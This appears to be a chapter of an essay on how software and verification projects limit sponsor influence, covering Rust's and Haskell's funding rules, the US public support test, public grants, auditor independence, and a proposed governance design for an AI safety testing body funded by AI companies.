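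## Funding rules that limit a sponsor's influence

The developers of a shared tool can rarely do without sponsors, but they can set rules for who may pay, how much and on what terms. The project behind Rust, a programming language that many companies use for system software, adopted detailed rules in 2026. These rules are a useful precedent for Lean because the FRO named Rust's foundation in its early roadmaps as a model for its own successor.

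### Rust's common fund

The Rust Project, a community of volunteer teams under a Leadership Council, develops the Rust language. The Rust Foundation, a separate non-profit, holds money and signs contracts but doesn't govern the code. In May 2026 the project accepted a request for comments, RFC 3931, on how the two should spend donations for maintenance. Under the Rust Project's *Rust Foundation Maintainer Fund* (2026), sponsors pay into one fund, and by default the project decides whom to hire as "Maintainers in Residence" and which part of Rust they will look after.

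Companies seldom pay on their own for someone to review other people's code, because the work doesn't advance any single company's goals. An employee who does it all day has little to show in a performance review and is easy to cut when budgets shrink. While rust-analyzer, which helps editors understand Rust code, had a paid reviewer, about 10 proposed changes were waiting at a time. After the reviewer changed jobs, the queue grew to more than 110. In June the Rust Project's *Launching the Rust Foundation Maintainers Fund* (2026) warned that key maintainers were losing funding because companies had shifted their budgets.

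A funding team and the foundation's staff choose the maintainers together. The RFC allows one member per company on a team of up to five, and two per company on a larger team. The team's first charter (nikomatsakis, 2026) allows only one per company, whatever the team's size. If a job change puts two members at the same company and neither steps down, the newer member automatically loses their seat.

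Maintainers divide their time between their team's needs and projects of their own choice. The balance varies, but the RFC suggests roughly half and half, based on the experience of the Python Software Foundation, which has paid similar maintainers since 2021. The first did only reviews and other chores, and found after a year or two that "there's not much joy in that". The split also limits a company's influence a little, because a company that gained control of a team's priorities would still control only part of each maintainer's time.

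Everyone gets the same rate, $10,000 a month for full-time work. Matsakis (2026) explains in *Funding team progress update* that this avoids paying people more for negotiating well or living somewhere expensive, though it also rules out some who need a higher salary. Forty-five people asked for funding, and the fund had $350,000 from Google, AWS, OpenAI and the Leadership Council's own budget. The Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence* names one full-time maintainer, three half-time ones and two people with grants. At the standard rates, the first four cost $300,000 a year for the equivalent of two and a half full-time maintainers.

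The contracts last a year. The team expects to renew them but can't promise to. It is considering three months' extra pay for full-time maintainers whose contracts it can't renew. It would have to set aside another $30,000 for each of them, which would leave less for hiring.

Pooling the money keeps sponsors out of individual decisions, but the team that allocates it still has to attract sponsors. Its first criterion is the effect on Rust's users. If two teams are in equally dire need, Matsakis writes, the one with the more visible effect gets priority because "that will help us in raising additional funding later". Work that sponsors don't notice can therefore miss out on funding even if they ask for nothing. However, the team's shortlist included Rust's moderators, who deal with contributors' conduct and would struggle to find a company to pay them.

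The RFC also lets the funding team offer large sponsors faster reviews and bug fixes and, if they pay a maintainer's whole cost, a choice of area. Sponsors can't buy a promise that the project will accept their code, and they can't choose who joins a team. In August Matsakis went further and wrote that the funding team would "happily accept restricted funding" for a particular team or even a named person, as long as that person did maintenance. One practical reason to accept such funding is that sponsors renew more readily when they can see what their money did, as the Python foundation has found. Its three paid maintainers each have their own corporate sponsor (Meta, Bloomberg and Vercel).

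The limit on colleagues still allows donors' employees to sit on the funding team. Matsakis, who works for AWS and argued there for its donation, is one of the team's four members and a director of the Rust Foundation. The rule limits AWS to one vote in four, which is much better than three but still gives the company a say. OpenAI is contributing $600,000 in all, including its fee as a top-level member, and the foundation lists an OpenAI employee as a director. In *On OpenAI's Support for Rust*, Lorusso stresses that decisions about the language stay with the project.

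### Haskell gives its members a say

The Haskell Foundation, which supports another programming language, took the opposite approach in the same month. It announced that it would spend most of its money on technical work and wanted its members "to have a voice in which projects we undertake" (Haskell Foundation, 2026). It also decided not to replace its departing executive director for now.

It was short of sponsors. Laurent René de Cotret, who chairs the board, said that prospective sponsors kept asking what they would get for their money. In the same discussion, a participant who signed as Simon described 18 months of conversations with companies that use Haskell. Their staff wanted to contribute, and the companies couldn't run without the language, but nobody could justify a donation to the chief financial officer. Simon thought a company might gladly pay 10% of the cost of an improvement,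 but never all of it.

Ten such companies could fund an improvement together, as in the example of the $6 million checker, if somebody found one that all ten wanted. Asking the members is a sensible way to find one, but they will mostly name problems they already have. Before Heartbleed, hardly anyone at a company that used OpenSSL would have asked for a review of the heartbeat code.

A user called Noon, who had once applied to be the foundation's director, thought the plan was a mistake. Noon argued that companies that care deeply about a technical feature pay for it themselves, and that donors give to a community with an inspiring vision. Simon replied that rich individuals donate because of a vision, but companies don't. René de Cotret called the plan an experiment, which seems right, since the new committee started only in October.

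The Haskell Foundation's Technical Leadership Committee has three to five members, who serve for three years and can spend money much more easily than the group it replaced. According to the foundation's *Call for Applications to the Technical Leadership Committee* (2026), the committee answers to the board, and anyone could apply by sending a cover letter and a vision for the technical agenda. A few large sponsors provide much of the foundation's income, so the members may end up speaking for them. Rust can give its sponsors less influence because Google, AWS and OpenAI all want it to do well. A project with fewer rich users has to offer each of them more.

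### A limit on any one donor

A US tax rule shows how a donor limit works, though it wasn't written for software. The law separates public charities from private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company and face stricter rules. Most charities that depend on donations must pass a public support test to remain public charities. In the test's basic form, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test* (2025) explains that a private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Government grants and gifts from other public charities generally count in full.

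Suppose a charity that develops a proof checker receives $20 million over five years, including $12 million from one AI company. Two percent of $20 million is $400,000, so only that much of the company's gift counts as public support. The result depends on who gave the other $8 million:

| Source of the other $8 million | Public support | Share of the total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments, or private donors who each gave less than $400,000 | $8.4 million | 42% | Passes |
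| Four other companies, with $2 million each | $2 million | 10% | Fails the one-third test |

In the first case, the charity passes easily even though one company supplies 60% of its money. That company could supply nearly 69%, because the other 31% plus the 2% that counts from the company would still make a third. In the second case, the charity must rely on a fallback for organisations with at least 10% public support. It must then show that it keeps seeking money from the public, and having a board that represents broad interests helps its case.

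If five companies gave $4 million each, the charity would also reach only 10%, though none of them would dominate it. Without other support, a charity would need at least 17 equal corporate donors to pass the one-third test. The test measures how widely a charity raises its money, which is related to a sponsor's influence but not the same.

A charity that fails both versions of the public support test for two years in a row becomes a private foundation under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). It then pays tax on its investment income and faces much tighter rules on dealings with its major donors. A donor can't avoid the 2% limit by giving through relatives or companies it controls, since the regulation counts them as one donor. But a charity can sometimes leave a large gift out of the calculation, generally if the gift came from a disinterested party, was attracted by the charity's public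 support, and was unusual or unexpected (EY, 2025).

Many shared tools avoid the rule because they are part of a larger host. If our proof checker belonged to a host with $400 million of support over the five years, the limit would be $8 million, and the $12 million gift would be 3% of the host's income. The host could easily pass the test while the checker still got 60% of its money from one company. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative both have such hosts. Trade associations such as the Linux Foundation, MLCommons and the Rust Foundation don't have to meet the test.

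A project could instead set its own limit, such as taking no more than 20% of its income from any one donor. With $8 million from everyone else, our charity could then accept only $2 million from the AI company, which is 20% of the $10 million total. It would have to turn down the other $10 million, half its budget, to avoid an influence that might never appear. I doubt many teams would do that. Taking the full gift in advance and spending it slowly is a cheaper protection.

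The Zig Software Foundation, which supports the Zig programming language, keeps large technology companies off its board to stay independent. It spends 92% of its money on paying contributors. The policy has reduced its dependence on those companies, but according to the Rust RFC, the foundation depends more on individual large donations.

### Public money and its conditions

Government funding avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because governments don't sell chatbots or chips. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays for maintenance and security work on free software that other software relies on. Developers propose the work, and the agency chooses what to finance. In early 2026 it funded a new infrastructure engineer at the Rust Foundation, Ubiratan Soares, according to News Radar's *Rust Foundation Update* (2026). Companies tend to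 leave this kind of work to each other. But the agency depends on the federal budget, and CSIRO's treatment of the seL4 team shows how quickly a public body can lose interest.

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to develop verification for AI that acts in the world. In the original plan, people write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen, such as an overloaded line. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the risk of an overload stays below an agreed level. A simpler program, the "gatekeeper", checks the proof before the proposal takes effect. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid, which is hard to write. Few AI companies would pay for research this far from their products, so public money can improve the research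 agenda here.

ARIA gives each programme director wide freedom to choose, stop or redirect projects. This gets unusual ideas funded quickly, but it makes the agenda depend heavily on one person's judgement. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have no right under it to see the agency's contracts.

In 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down $1.5 million from the US National Science Foundation because of the conditions attached. The money was partly for tools that would check every package uploaded to the public index where programmers get Python code. The terms required the Python foundation to affirm that it would not run programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. They applied to everything it did, not just the security work, and the government could have demanded back money already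 spent. The Python foundation judged the risk too great, given its annual budget of around $5 million and a mission that includes a diverse community.

Alex Gerko's gift, by contrast, was earmarked for Lean's interface, and no conditions on the rest of the FRO's work have been published. A government grant can therefore give the funder more power than a financier's donation. Refusing the government's terms made the Python foundation more dependent on an AI company, because Anthropic soon pledged it the same sum, $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security.

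### Disclosure, recusal and auditors

Publishing a funding agreement takes almost no effort if the sponsor doesn't insist on secrecy, and it would have spared Epoch AI its embarrassment over FrontierMath. The useful details are the amount, the payment dates, who owns the results, who sees test data early and who can block publication. The Rust Foundation has published OpenAI's total of $600,000, but its announcement doesn't separate the membership fee from the money for maintainers. Through disclosure, users learn about a sponsor's influence, but the influence isn't reduced, and knowing about it isn't much help when there is only one tool.

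Recusal means that people stay out of decisions in which they or their employers have a stake. This can be hard on a small organisation. If the seL4 Foundation's five directors had to vote on a contract for Proofcraft, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein would have to recuse themselves, leaving three people to decide without two of the board's best experts on the proofs. Recusal also doesn't address interests that all the sponsors share, such as wanting an easier safety test.

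Financial auditors have struggled with the same problem for much longer. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, but the company pays for it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. For companies listed on US stock exchanges, the act brought in these rules:

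- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets the fee.
- The auditor can't sell the same client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its accounting systems.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to somebody else after five years.
- An audit firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on its audit in the previous year.
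- A public board inspects the audit firms, paid for mainly by a levy on listed companies.

The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow extensions. A new firm is less attached to the client, but it knows less about the business, so it may miss problems in the first year.

The usual objection is that audited companies still pay their auditors. An auditor who is too strict can lose the client, and the committee that does the hiring belongs to the company. There is good evidence that this matters from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second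 team rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it doesn't show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself.

### A test paid for by six AI companies

Suppose six AI companies want to finance safety tests for their own models. Under Rust's rules, they would pay into one fund, and no company could reserve its share for a test its models do well on. Each could have at most one employee on the committee that chooses the staff, and the staff would choose some of the tests. But all six would gain from easier tests, so most committee members should come from outside these companies. Haskell's approach, which would let the companies choose what to test, is a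 bad way to decide which dangers to test for, though it is fine for choosing which file formats to support.

Under the one-third test, the six companies could supply at most about $9.4 million of the $12 million budget. Their combined gifts would count as public support only up to 12% of that budget, so governments, other charities and small donors would have to provide another 21%, or about $2.6 million. The charity would need to apply this limit to the $12 million budget, not to the budget of a large host organization.

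The public share of the funding should come from more than one government and run for several years. Governments should attach conditions only to the test and have no right to reclaim money over the organisation's unrelated activities.

Before anyone writes a question, the companies would have to publish their agreement, including who can see the questions and when. None of them could veto results. If a company disputed its score, people from outside the industry would have to settle the dispute. The company's employees would stay out of the decision, as would its competitors' employees, who would have reasons to want the score low.

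The organisation would borrow from the audit rules and the Gujarat experiment. It would assign testers to companies at random and pay them the same whatever they found. Testers couldn't also sell companies help with improving their scores. A second team would repeat some of the testers' work. Each company would commit to several years of fees, so that it couldn't stop paying after a bad result.

A sponsor would also have to promise the testers access to its next models before their release. Otherwise it could keep paying in full and still punish the testers by making them wait until launch day. The organisation could let companies advertise their results under the test's name only if they accepted these rules, much as the seL4 trademark comes with conditions. However, a company with a popular enough model might decide that it didn't need the name.
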